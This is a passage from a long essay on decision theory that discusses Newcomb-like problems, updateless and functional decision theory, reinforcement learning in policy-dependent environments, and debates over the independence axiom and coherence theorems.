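Each rule has a different best policy. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, the agent should leave the $1,000 when box B is full and take it when box B is empty. If the predictor instead considers what she would do on seeing an empty box, she should take the $1,000 when box B is full and leave it when box B is empty. In the 1% of cases when this predictor is wrong, she takes only the empty box and gets nothing. Her utility function is the same under both rules and ranks more dollars above fewer.

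Yudkowsky and Soares call one-boxing under their rule precisely equivalent to paying the driver. In both cases, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if they predict that the agent will then give up $1,000. Yet many philosophers who would pay the driver would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing affects people's intuitions, because the box story makes the abandoned money vivid, while the desert story makes death vivid and involves betraying a rescuer. The equivalence holds for the choice that people disagree about, but it is not quite complete, since an agent who sees an empty box can still take $1,000, whereas a hitchhiker left in the desert has nothing to decide.

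An evidential agent's choices can also mislead an observer. When both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent who sees that box B is full takes both, so the predictor nearly always leaves it empty for her. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold. Someone who saw only the purchase might conclude that she dislikes knowing things, when in fact she wants the million.

### What an observer would infer

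Suppose an observer assumes that people always choose the act whose consequences they like best. He sees an agent pick up a $20 note and infers that she prefers more money to less. Later, after she has arrived safely in the city, he sees her give $1,000 to a driver who can no longer do anything for her. Under his assumption, no utility function over money and survival alone fits both choices.

He could give her a separate utility function for each context, so that money is good in the street and bad at the cash machine. Or he could add something else she values, such as gratitude or honesty. Neither would explain her choice with the transparent boxes, where she has made no promise, so he would have to add something more. But she values only money and her own survival. His mistake was to assume that she compares only the consequences her act can still affect.

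Watching more people at the cash machine wouldn't help much. If equal numbers of payers and refusers start out in the desert, and the driver rescues 99% of the payers and 1% of the refusers, the observer sees 99 people pay for every one who refuses. He doesn't see the refusers who died in the desert, although their deaths are why paying is a good policy.

The agent's beliefs can also explain her choice. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a causal agent who suspects she may be inside the predictor's simulation. In one example, with the ordinary opaque box, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he fills the box at random. On tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulated agent takes one box. His accuracy is therefore 75%. Before the toss, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000, against $251,000 for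 two-boxing.

An agent who faces the boxes could be in any of three positions: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. Suppose she gives each a probability of 1/3 and cares about the money that the real agent receives. Taking one box causes the real box to contain $1,000,000 if she is simulated, and costs her $1,000 if she is real. The expected gain is (1,000,000 − 1,000 − 1,000)/3, or about $332,667, so she takes one box. A functional agent with the same utilities would do the same. Even an observer who knew that both wanted only money couldn't tell from this choice which decision theory either followed.

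### Environments that respond to the policy

The predictors in these problems respond to what the agent would do, and standard models of learning leave no room for that. In a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, define a Newcomblike decision process, in which both also depend on the policy:

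- T(s, a, π) gives the next state, s′.
- R(s, a, s′, π) gives the reward.

Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent takes, and π is its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. T and R may both involve chance.

Self-driving cars are an everyday example. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and the careful days would probably go better. But if every car of that type always drove carefully, people would learn to cut in front of them. The daily experiment would miss this drawback because the drawback comes from the policy, not from any one day's driving.

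In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x. The expected rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10x.
- Two-boxing: 10x + 5.
- The policy as a whole: x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x.

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the policy's value rises with x, the probability of taking one box, from 5 for an agent who always takes both to 10 for an agent who always takes one.

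Bell and colleagues study value-based learners in such environments. These learners estimate the future reward of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The central theorem assumes that a learner almost always does this in the long run, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the policy settles, it must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting, meaning that every action the learner still takes there is optimal given that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is strongly ratifiable, so a learner rewarded only with money cannot settle on the policy that earns the most.

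A weaker result covers learners whose estimates become accurate only for actions they keep trying. The actions such a learner still takes must all be equally good, but the ones it has abandoned may be better. A learner that always takes one box meets this condition because it has only one action to compare. Two learners with the same reward could therefore end up making opposite choices if one of them stopped exploring.

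Some learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death can predict the traveller's probabilities but not the result of her randomising. Her best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2. A learner that always favours one action, apart from increasingly rare experiments, never mixes evenly, so it can't settle on any policy if it keeps exploring.

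They also construct a three-action example, the Repellor Problem, in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. They prove that a class of learners almost surely never converges to this policy. The class includes learners that choose actions with higher estimates more often and gradually become less random, provided that they keep exploring and update every action's estimate at the same rate.

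A learner's policy can keep changing even if the proportion of time it spends on each action settles down. For single-state problems and learners that end up nearly always taking the apparently best action, Bell and colleagues prove three conditions on those proportions:

- Actions that keep a positive share must earn the same when the agent always plays them.
- If several actions keep a positive share, each must have a rival that looks at least as good while the agent is mostly playing it. Otherwise, the agent would have no reason to switch.
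- An action can dwindle to a zero share while the agent still tries it infinitely often only if it looks no better than one of the surviving actions when tried alongside it, or is worse when always played. This assumes that nearly all the experiments happen while the agent is mostly playing the surviving actions.

The first condition rules out a stable alternation between taking one box and taking both in their Newcomb's problem, because always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. They suspect that in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, even the proportions of rock, paper and scissors never settle. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

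The theorems concern learners that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues cite other work in which learners assign values to whole policies and converge on the best policy they consider. The result for Newcomb's problem also assumes that the predictor anticipates only the probabilities of the agent's actions. In the more common version, she predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version. If the predictor is accurate enough, one-boxing earns more on average, so a value-based learner that tries both options will come to prefer one-boxing.

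Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares policies directly. When it can't assign probabilities to some possibilities, it judges each policy by its worst case. In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor has accuracy α and reads the agent's probability x of one-boxing. The agent's expected winnings are then:

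10 × [ x(2α − 1) + 1 − α ] + (1 − x)

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing. The total rises with x when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below 0.55. The agent chose optimally, taking one box above that threshold and both boxes below it. Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could discover such a predictor for itself. In this problem, raising the predictor's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.56 reverses the best choice for an agent who wants only money.

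In a Newcomblike decision process, the reward function R takes the policy as an input, so rewards can depend on the policy itself, including what the agent would do elsewhere. They don't in Newcomb's problem, where the policy affects only the probabilities. But in one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the agent loses reward if its policy departs from an even mix of two actions, whichever action it takes. A context-free utility function could represent that only if the outcome included the agent's policy.

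### One hundred choices

If an agent's behaviour depends on who has predicted it, a description of that behaviour may need a long list of exceptions. In an invented example, an agent faces 100 yes-or-no choices, each of which offers her more money now. The rule "take more money now" correctly predicts all but 10 of her choices.

We could complete the description by listing the failures. There are about 1.73 × 10¹³ ways to pick 10 choices out of 100, so identifying the 10 failures takes about 44 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. Specifying that there are 10 takes up to 7 more. The total is about 51 bits, compared with 100 for writing out every choice.

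Suppose that in each of the 10 exceptions, somebody had predicted her choice and would have withheld something more valuable if she were going to take the money. If our model of the world already includes these predictors, the instruction "follow the policy that earns the most money" accounts for all 100 choices, so we no longer need the 44 bits or the count of exceptions.

Someone who knew nothing about decision theory could save most of those bits too. Suppose the record of each choice has 20 yes-or-no labels, one of which records whether anybody predicted the choice. Specifying that label takes about 4.3 bits. If it applies to 12 choices, and the agent turned down the money in only 10 of them, identifying the other two takes about 6 more bits. The saving also grows with the number of choices. If there were a million choices and a tenth of them were exceptions, listing the exceptions would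 take about 469,000 bits, but specifying the label would still take 4.3.

Dependence on context therefore doesn't make a description long by itself. We need to list the exceptions only when no shorter rule picks them out, which could happen in a world with a great many predictors that each follow their own rule. For example, specifying which of the three rules for transparent boxes a predictor follows takes about 1.6 bits, and we would have to do this for every predictor the agent meets. A causal agent takes both boxes under all three rules, so a description of her behaviour could leave the rules out.

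### Two readings of the same agent

We can describe what an agent values in different ways even when we know her whole policy. At the cash machine, the functional agent knows she is safe, but she decides to pay using a calculation that still includes the possibility that the driver leaves her in the desert.

On one reading, she cares about outcomes across all the possibilities, weighted by the probabilities they had before she observed anything. Finding herself in the city doesn't make her care more about the possibility that turned out to be actual. She gives up $1,000 in this one because the policy of paying does better across all the possibilities. This reading doesn't depend on whether unrealised possibilities exist in some sense.

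On another reading, she cares only about the actual world, and only about whether her act there maximises a fixed function F that scores acts, with F(pay) = −10,990 and F(refuse) = −990,000. The probabilities used to calculate F are constants in the formula that defines the right act for her. They no longer express her beliefs, since she knows that she has reached the city. She resembles a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they are right and not by their results. Paying is the right act, so she gets everything she values by paying.

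This reading separates the agent's aims from her designer's. Suppose the designer will receive whatever the agent ends up with and must write the agent's program before the agent meets any predictors. The designer wants money and can do no better than to build in F. The agent herself may not care about money. In counterfactual mugging, she gives away money because of what she would have received had a coin landed the other way. If she does not care about money, she loses dollars but nothing that matters to her.

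The deontological reading suits a programmed agent better than a hitchhiker, who presumably cares about being alive. But both readings predict the same acts in every situation, so we could not tell from any record of behaviour which is correct.

Whether the utility function is context-free depends on what the agent cares about. If she cares about all the possibilities, her utility function covers money and survival, and each is worth the same everywhere. If she cares only about maximising F, giving away $1,000 has the highest possible value at the cash machine and none in the street, where nobody has predicted anything. That function depends on context, but it may still be compact, because a program for F needs only the utilities of money and survival, the prior probabilities and the rule for combining them. F differs from the wrapper because it computes which act is best instead of looking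 it up in a finished policy. But F includes beliefs that we would otherwise count as part of the world-model, so the whole description is no shorter.

Both readings assume that each possible world has its own probability and utility, and that the agent maximises the weighted sum. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory is more general because it also lets an agent value combinations of what happens in different worlds, for example by wanting the same thing to happen in all of them. The value of one world's history would then depend on what happens in the others, so even the first reading would not yield a context-free function over what happens in a single world.

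### Whether utility must attach to local outcomes

If the agent cares about maximising F, her utility depends on which act she performs as well as on what she ends up with. Many economists and psychologists would not allow this. Schwarz calls their position localism in a blog post, *Localism in decision theory*. Localists define outcomes by a restricted list of features, such as the agent's money or well-being, and leave out the act, the state of the world in which she chose it, and her alternatives.

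Schwarz rejects localism because people care about more than such lists include. Someone who sells a concert ticket for $50 and someone who declines to buy one for $50 may end up with the same money and no ticket, but the seller may feel she has lost something. Schwarz doesn't think that makes her irrational. He also thinks preferences like those in Allais's problem count only against localist versions of decision theory.

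The philosopher Lara Buchak defends localism in *Risk and Rationality*. She argues that if utilities may depend on anything, then for any behaviour, some combination of utilities and probabilities will justify it. Decision theory could then no longer serve as a standard of rational choice. It would also be useless for inferring people's beliefs and desires from their choices, because many very different combinations would fit the same choices.

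Schwarz replies that decision theory can still tell people what to choose, given their beliefs and desires, and can still constrain their preferences. It only stops ruling out patterns of choice without considering the beliefs and desires behind them. His example is a poker player who takes wild risks. If she plays for the thrill, she may be perfectly rational. If she also wants to be someone who makes money in the long run, her desires conflict, and that conflict explains what is wrong better than a rule that only money counts.

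On the second point, Schwarz grants that many combinations of beliefs and desires generally fit the same choices, but answers that hardly anyone thinks choices alone determine what people believe and want, since beliefs also depend on what people perceive. And if we do need constraints, localism is a strange one, because it permits a basic desire for a number of dollars divisible by 217 but excludes a desire to keep one's integrity. We could instead rule out the bizarre desires and allow the sensible ones.

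Schwarz is convincing about rationality. Somebody who pays the driver because she values keeping her word is making no mistake. But his concession about choices applies directly to the observer at the cash machine, who can explain the payment in several ways:

- A causal agent values keeping her word at more than $1,000.
- A functional agent values only money and survival.
- A causal agent values only money and survival but suspects that she is in the driver's simulation.

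Only the agent who values keeping her word needs a utility function with a non-local feature. Accepting logical decision theory therefore doesn't require giving up localism, and the theory can even explain behaviour that a localist who assumed causal decision theory would have to call irrational.

A non-local feature needn't make a utility function much longer, either. *Separability*, a chapter from Schwarz's course on decision theory, describes an agent who cares about ten independent yes-or-no features. Each of their 1,024 combinations may need its own number. But if her values are additive, so that each feature adds a fixed amount whatever the others are, ten numbers are enough. Adding "I kept my word" as an eleventh feature then takes only one more number, whereas without additivity it could double the list to 2,048.

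In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved when this shortcut is available. Suppose an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and at least three features matter to her. Then, apart from a technical condition for infinite cases, her values are additive if and only if her preferences are strongly separable, meaning that when two outcomes share some features, her ranking of them doesn't depend on what those shared features are. Schwarz suggests that if preferences over a list of features are not separable, the list probably omits something the agent cares about at a basic level.

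That advice could mislead our observer, because separability concerns preferences between outcomes and he has seen only acts. The agent took money in the street and gave it away in the city, so her preference for money seems to depend on where she is, and he may conclude that his list of her values is incomplete. But if she could simply choose between reaching the city with $1,000 more or $1,000 less, with nobody predicting her answer, she would choose more.

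To distinguish the three agents, he would have to see what they do in other situations. Suppose a driver rescues everyone, whether or not he expects them to pay. The agent who values keeping her word still pays if she has promised to, while the other two keep their money. Now suppose a driver predicts accurately by studying each hitchhiker's reasoning on paper, and everyone knows he never runs simulations. The functional agent pays him, but the causal agent who had suspected a simulation no longer has a reason to.

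## Whether an updateless agent has reason to maximise expected utility

So far, the functional agent has ranked her policies by expected utility only because her formula requires it. The formula could be justified by showing that her preferences ought to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Independence is the hardest of these to defend, and the usual argument for it is that a trader could take money from anyone who violates it. Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, argues that this argument depends on an assumption that updateless agents reject.

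### How violating independence can cost money

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells an example Howard Raiffa published in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An agent will draw one ball at 9:00. If it is orange, she receives a prize Q. If it is white, she chooses at 9:05 between A, which pays $1,000,000 for certain, and B, which pays $5,000,000 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. At 8:55 she must announce which she will choose if the ball is white.

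Suppose Q is nothing. At 8:55, A offers an 11% chance of $1,000,000 and B a 10% chance of $5,000,000, and someone with Allais's preferences prefers B. But once she has drawn a white ball, the choice is between a certain $1,000,000 and a gamble, and she may well prefer A. A trader can charge her a dollar at 8:55 to change her plan from A to B and another dollar at 9:05 to change it back, so she pays $2 to end up with her original plan. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such cases to defend requirements of rationality, by arguing that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would sometimes pay for something she could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decisions she would face.

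The argument makes two assumptions about a rational agent:

- Dynamic consistency: she carries out her plan when the time comes.
- Consequentialism: when she chooses, she considers only what can still happen. (The term has a different meaning in ethics.)

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that these assumptions together imply independence. In Raiffa's example, Q is no longer possible at 9:05, so by consequentialism it can't affect her choice between A and B. By dynamic consistency, her plan at 8:55 must match that choice, so Q can't affect her plan either, which is what independence requires.

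### Garrabrant's objection

In a December 2022 forum comment, Garrabrant called the concept of expected utility maximisation a mistake. He was discussing an essay in which Yudkowsky defends independence with an example much like Raiffa's. At one step, the agent has seen how a coin landed, thinks she has a 90% chance of $5,000,000 and a 10% chance of nothing, and no longer cares what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for utility functions assumes or implies that agents stop caring about such alternatives, which updateless agents don't do.

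An updateless agent with Allais's preferences would be safe from Raiffa's trader. At 8:55 she compares whole policies and prefers "B if the ball is white". At 9:05 she still compares whole policies, including the 89% chance of an orange ball, so she still prefers B and won't pay to change. An agent who picks a policy once and sticks to it is consistent over time, however she ranked the policies. One participant in the thread was therefore wrong to suggest that an updateless agent must already accept independence to be consistent over time.

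Garrabrant acknowledges that functional and updateless decision theory both use expected utility, but he thinks their proponents never reconsidered whether they still had a reason to. He does not claim that updateless agents must violate independence. An agent could instead start with any complete ranking of lotteries, work out which lottery each policy leads to, and choose the policy whose lottery ranks highest. This would keep the policy-level reasoning about predictors that logical decision theorists care about.

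Garrabrant also thinks that anyone who accepts the usual argument for independence should, for the same reasons, accept arguments for updating on observations. Agents who update are not reflectively stable, meaning that they would want to change how they make decisions. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, an agent in the desert who expects to refuse payment in the city would want to become someone who pays. Garrabrant doesn't expect machine-learning systems to be updateless from the start, but he thinks those that can easily inspect and modify themselves might quickly become so. He thinks the usual reasons to expect such systems to acquire utility functions are equally reasons to expect them to become updateless.

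### Counterfactual mugging

One commenter found it crazy for an agent to base her choices on possibilities she can no longer affect. Garrabrant replied by pointing to counterfactual mugging, a problem in which the agent's choice does affect the possibility she has ruled out.

A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $50. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000 if and only if he predicts that she would have paid him on tails. The coin has landed tails, and he is asking for the money. Paying now gains her nothing. With a perfect predictor, the two policies have these results:

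| Policy | Tails | Heads | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$50 | $1,000,000 | $499,975 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays, and the predictor needn't be perfect. If he is right with probability p, the expected value of paying is 500,000p − 25 and that of refusing is 500,000(1 − p), so paying is better whenever p is above 0.500025.

A commenter in the same thread argued that anyone who pays violates independence. Let N be keeping the $50, P be handing it over, and M be receiving $1,000,000 if the agent would have paid and nothing otherwise. The agent prefers N to P, but prefers an even chance of P or M to an even chance of N or M. The commenter noticed a problem with this argument, since the value of M depends on the choice between P and N.

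That dependence means that independence doesn't apply. The axiom compares mixtures that share a component, and these two mixtures don't, because M is $1,000,000 for a payer and $0 for a refuser. We can check what the agent would prefer if the other half really were the same:

- An even chance of losing $50 or gaining $1,000,000 is worth $499,975.
- An even chance of losing nothing or gaining $1,000,000 is worth $500,000.

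She prefers the second lottery, as independence requires, but no policy gives it to her. She pays because paying has an expected value of $499,975 and refusing has an expected value of $0, and a utility function over dollars accounts for this choice. Counterfactual mugging therefore gives no reason to abandon expected utility, provided that the agent applies it to policies. But it does give a reason to reject consequentialism in Hammond's sense, and his argument for independence needs that assumption. An agent who pays the mugger can satisfy independence, but she can't use Hammond's argument to show that she must.

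A variant in which the predictor asks for money whichever way the coin lands is a stronger challenge to people who still feel that she is throwing away $50 on tails. Suppose, with invented stakes, that he always asks for $1, and has already taken $100 from anyone he predicts would have refused if the coin had landed the other way. However the coin lands, someone who always pays loses $1, while someone who always refuses loses $100. But once the coin has landed, refusing still saves $1, so an agent who considers only what she can still affect will refuse and end up worse off in every possible case.

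### Machina's answer to the money pump

Economists had already found a way for an agent to violate independence without losing money to a trader. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended it by rejecting consequentialism. On his view, as Lotito explains, a risk the agent has already run is used up, but it still matters to her later choices. At each choice, she should compare the complete lotteries she faced at the start, including the parts that didn't come true.

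Suppose, as before, that the orange ball pays nothing, and that the agent prefers B in advance but would prefer A if someone simply offered her the two options. Lotito distinguishes several ways in which she could handle the conflict:

| Agent | Plan at 8:55 | Choice at 9:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic: ignores that her preference will change | B | A |
| Sophisticated: predicts her later choice and plans around it | A | A |
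| Machina's: keeps counting the risk she has borne | B | B |

Lotito considers Machina's agent essentially the same as the "resolute" chooser that Edward McClennen described in 1990, who settles on a plan and then follows it. The sophisticated agent never breaks a plan, but she ends up with an 11% chance of $1,000,000 when she would rather have a 10% chance of $5,000,000. She would pay to have her later choice removed, although she could get the 10% chance of $5,000,000 for free by sticking to a plan.

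Machina's agent and the updateless agent both keep counting possibilities they know didn't happen. But Machina's decision trees contain no predictors, so the orange ball yields Q whatever the agent would have done with a white one. She needs to consider Q only because her preferences don't treat the branches separately, and an agent who maximised expected utility could ignore it. In counterfactual mugging, even an expected utility maximiser has to consider the heads branch, because what happens there depends on her policy.

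Gustafsson objects to resolute choice with a dilemma. At 9:05, either the agent prefers A and acts against her own preference, or she has come to prefer B and has abandoned the preferences she was supposed to defend. An updateless agent can answer that her only preferences are between policies, and that those never changed. This answer is consistent, but it may not help someone who feels drawn to A at 9:05 very much.

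DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, rejects the other assumption in Hammond's argument. He relies on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which holds that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. If the agent at 9:05 has no duty to do what she planned at 8:55, losing $2 between those times needn't show that she was irrational at either. DiGiovanni is sceptical of updateless decision theory for the same reason. His position therefore undermines the money-pump defence of independence too, but it doesn't support an agent who pays the mugger because of a policy she would have chosen earlier.

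### Alice, Bob and California

In a post about what he calls geometric rationality, Garrabrant gives an example of a real violation of independence. Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would choose Boston if those were the only options. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like California much better than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob will already have had the benefit of the 80% chance.

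Garrabrant's rule ranks lotteries by a geometric mean. For two people with equal weight, Alice and Bob, this is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. The 80% in this example is Garrabrant's, but he gives no utilities, so the ones below are invented to fit his description, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.346 |
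| Boston | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.447 |
| California | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.632 |
| 80% California, 20% Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.608 |
| 80% California, 20% Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.600 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta. Yet they prefer an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta to an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Boston. No utility function over the three places can represent both preferences as maximising expected utility, because the first requires Boston to have a higher utility than Atlanta and the second requires the reverse.

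A trader might try to profit by waiting until the job falls through and then offering to let Alice and Bob move to Boston for a penny. They decline because they are updateless. They still count the 80% chance that Bob would have been in California, and they still think it fair that Alice gets her way. Garrabrant also imagines that they never discussed the alternative until the job offer was withdrawn. Even then, they might choose Atlanta because they would have agreed to it had they thought about it earlier.

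One commenter proposed replacing the couple's rule with a single utility function that follows Bob's preferences if the offer came and Alice's if it didn't. In the commenter's numbers, Bob gives California 1, Boston 0.5 and Atlanta 0, while Alice gives Atlanta 0.3 and the other two 0. The plan that ends in Atlanta is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, against 0.8 for the plan that ends in Boston. With this function the couple maximise expected utility, and the commenter finds this picture more natural because the couple care about events in the world, not about probabilities.

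This keeps the axiom but gives up context-freedom. Living in Atlanta is now worth 0.3 if Bob was turned down and nothing if he wasn't. Broome would say that these are two different outcomes, but the function also has to distinguish being turned down from never having had a chance, because the couple would have chosen Boston if California had never been possible. With the invented utilities, the ranking flips when the chance of the job is one half. If the chance had been 40%, they would have gone to Boston after a rejection, so the value of Atlanta has to depend on how likely the job was as well as on whether Bob got it.

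Garrabrant's rule avoids this problem. Six numbers and a geometric mean specify the couple's policy at every probability. Alice's and Bob's utility functions are both context-free. The couple's policy therefore has a compact description built from utility functions, but it does not maximise the expected value of any one of them.

Several readers denied that the couple are an agent. One argued that they have no preferences, only a procedure for making joint decisions, and that calling the procedure "rationality" only causes confusion. The same reader pointed out that Alice and Bob could do better with an insurance arrangement in which they move to Boston if the job falls through and Bob compensates Alice. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximise the sum of their utilities if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he had chosen a decision too big for compensation to be practical.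 He also asked why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple don't, since he thinks an individual can reasonably treat her own competing wishes the way Alice and Bob treat each other's.

Readers also cited John Harsanyi's 1950s theorem that a group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the theorem assumes that the group's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it can't show that they should satisfy them.

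Wei Dai had earlier described a simpler case, in which two AI systems consider merging. One wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each assigns a utility of 1 to success and 0 to failure. If they built a successor that maximised the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the odds were 51% to 49%, so the system with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that tossed a coin, but no expected utility maximiser strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, because an average can't exceed the larger of the numbers averaged. A successor that maximised the geometric mean of the two systems' expected utilities could prefer the toss. If the chosen goal is sure to succeed, pursuing either goal outright scores √(1 × 0) = 0, while the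 toss scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

A commenter suggested that the two systems toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser for whichever goal wins. This gives both systems a fair chance, and the successor satisfies independence. This works because the builders settle fairness before the successor exists. Alice and Bob can't hand their decision to anyone else, so they have to keep caring about fairness after they learn the result.

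### An agent with only one decision to make

In the discussion of Garrabrant's comment, Vladimir Nesov offered a different reason to doubt that updateless agents need utility functions. Coherence concerns whether an agent's decision in one situation fits with its decisions in others. An updateless agent makes a single decision, the choice of a policy, so it has no other decision to be coherent with.

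In counterfactual mugging, an agent's choice to pay shows that it ranks a fair gamble between −$50 and $1,000,000 above nothing. It doesn't show whether the agent would rank that gamble above a guaranteed $400,000, because nobody offers it $400,000. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem constructs a utility function from such comparisons. Nesov says that asking for them amounts to asking what the agent would do if most of its policies became unavailable after its preferences were settled but before it chose, and if it updated on that fact. The agent is not in that situation.

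Garrabrant agreed, and said this made it weird to formalise updateless decision theory in terms of expected utility. Another participant was blunter, arguing that the prior fixes the probabilities, so choosing a policy only determines which outcomes go with them. Different updateless agents may prefer different results, and having such preferences doesn't require them to maximise the average of a utility function.

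Nesov's argument is convincing about what an updateless agent needs in order to act, but weaker as a claim about how to describe one. Whoever writes the agent's program usually doesn't know which policies will be available, so the program has to work for many possible problems. We can reasonably ask whether its answers to those problems are consistent with each other, although this doesn't show that independence is the right standard of coherence. As the wrapper showed, we learn very little from finding a utility function that fits a single choice of policy.

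Nesov did not regard his argument as a victory for updatelessness. He thinks any decision theory needs a principle of coherence, though nobody has yet made clear what kind, and that pure updatelessness has no place for one. A single decision produces all of an updateless agent's actions, whereas an agent who updates makes many decisions, which are united by a shared preference. Expected utility theory has such a preference but updates without justification, while updatelessness avoids updating but can't explain what the shared preference would be. Nesov concluded that neither could refute the other in its present state, and that "expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness".

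### When the other possibility is another place

Wei Dai questioned independence for a related reason in 2009, thirteen years before Garrabrant's comment. His post was about indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when you are rather than what the world is like. Independence seems sensible when the probabilities are assigned to different possible worlds, since only one of them is actual and what happens in the others can't matter. But when they are assigned to different places in the same world, what happens in one place may well matter in another.

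In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works. You and the copy should both press C.

Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that each is equally likely to work. Whichever button you both press, the vaccine you receive works with probability 1/2. If we assign utilities to what happens in your own room and average them, the average is the same for all three buttons. But pressing A or B leaves a 1/2 chance that neither of you is immune, while pressing C guarantees that one of you is. Dai observes that "immunizes me with vaccine A" has no utility by itself, because its value depends on what the other person received.

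Assigning utilities to whole worlds solves this, since "one of us is immune" is then a single outcome with a fixed value. But Dai pointed out that the probability of being in one room or the other then no longer affects the decision. He concluded that people arguing about such probabilities should first explain what purpose those probabilities serve.

Nesov replied that the problem extends beyond indexical uncertainty, because possible worlds can "trade with each other". In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent gives up $50 in one world to gain $1,000,000 in another. He called independence an approximation that fails once agents can study counterfactuals. But trade alone doesn't violate independence, as the sums for the mugging show. An agent violates it only if, like the couple, it cares how good and bad luck are distributed across the possibilities. Considering whole worlds instead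 of single places doesn't help in the couple's case, because the California that makes Atlanta fair is in a different possible world.

### Whether there are coherence theorems

Writers who use coherence arguments like those Shah criticised often cite theorems in support. The philosopher Elliott Thornley and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks checked these theorems and concluded that none states that agents who don't maximise expected utility will follow dominated strategies. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or Savage's theorem. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences.

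The complete class theorem comes closest to giving an updateless agent reason to maximise expected utility. As Thornley and Hendrycks state it, a policy that assigns actions to observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. They object that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

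This theorem is more relevant here than the others because it concerns whole policies and doesn't require an agent to stop caring about excluded possibilities. It therefore looks like an argument for expected utility that an updateless agent could accept. But it assumes the value of each result in each circumstance and derives only the probabilities. It also rules out very little. In counterfactual mugging, paying does better on heads and refusing does better on tails, so neither policy dominates. Paying has the higher expected value if the prior probability of heads is above about 0.00005, and refusing does if it is lower.

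Alice and Bob show what it means to take those values as given. Under both of their plans, they go to California if the job comes through. If it doesn't, they go to Boston under one plan and Atlanta under the other, and they prefer Boston to Atlanta. They chose the Atlanta plan, which is dominated if we compare the plans one circumstance at a time. But Thornley and Hendrycks call a strategy dominated only if it is worse in some respect that the agent cares about and better in none, and Atlanta is better for Alice. So whether the plan is dominated depends on whether we may judge each possibility separately, which is what the two sides disagree about.

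Most of Thornley and Hendrycks's argument concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent can always compare two options. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Because she can't rank them, she might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. She can avoid this with a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under the assumptions Thornley and Hendrycks make, this policy never requires her to act against her preferences.

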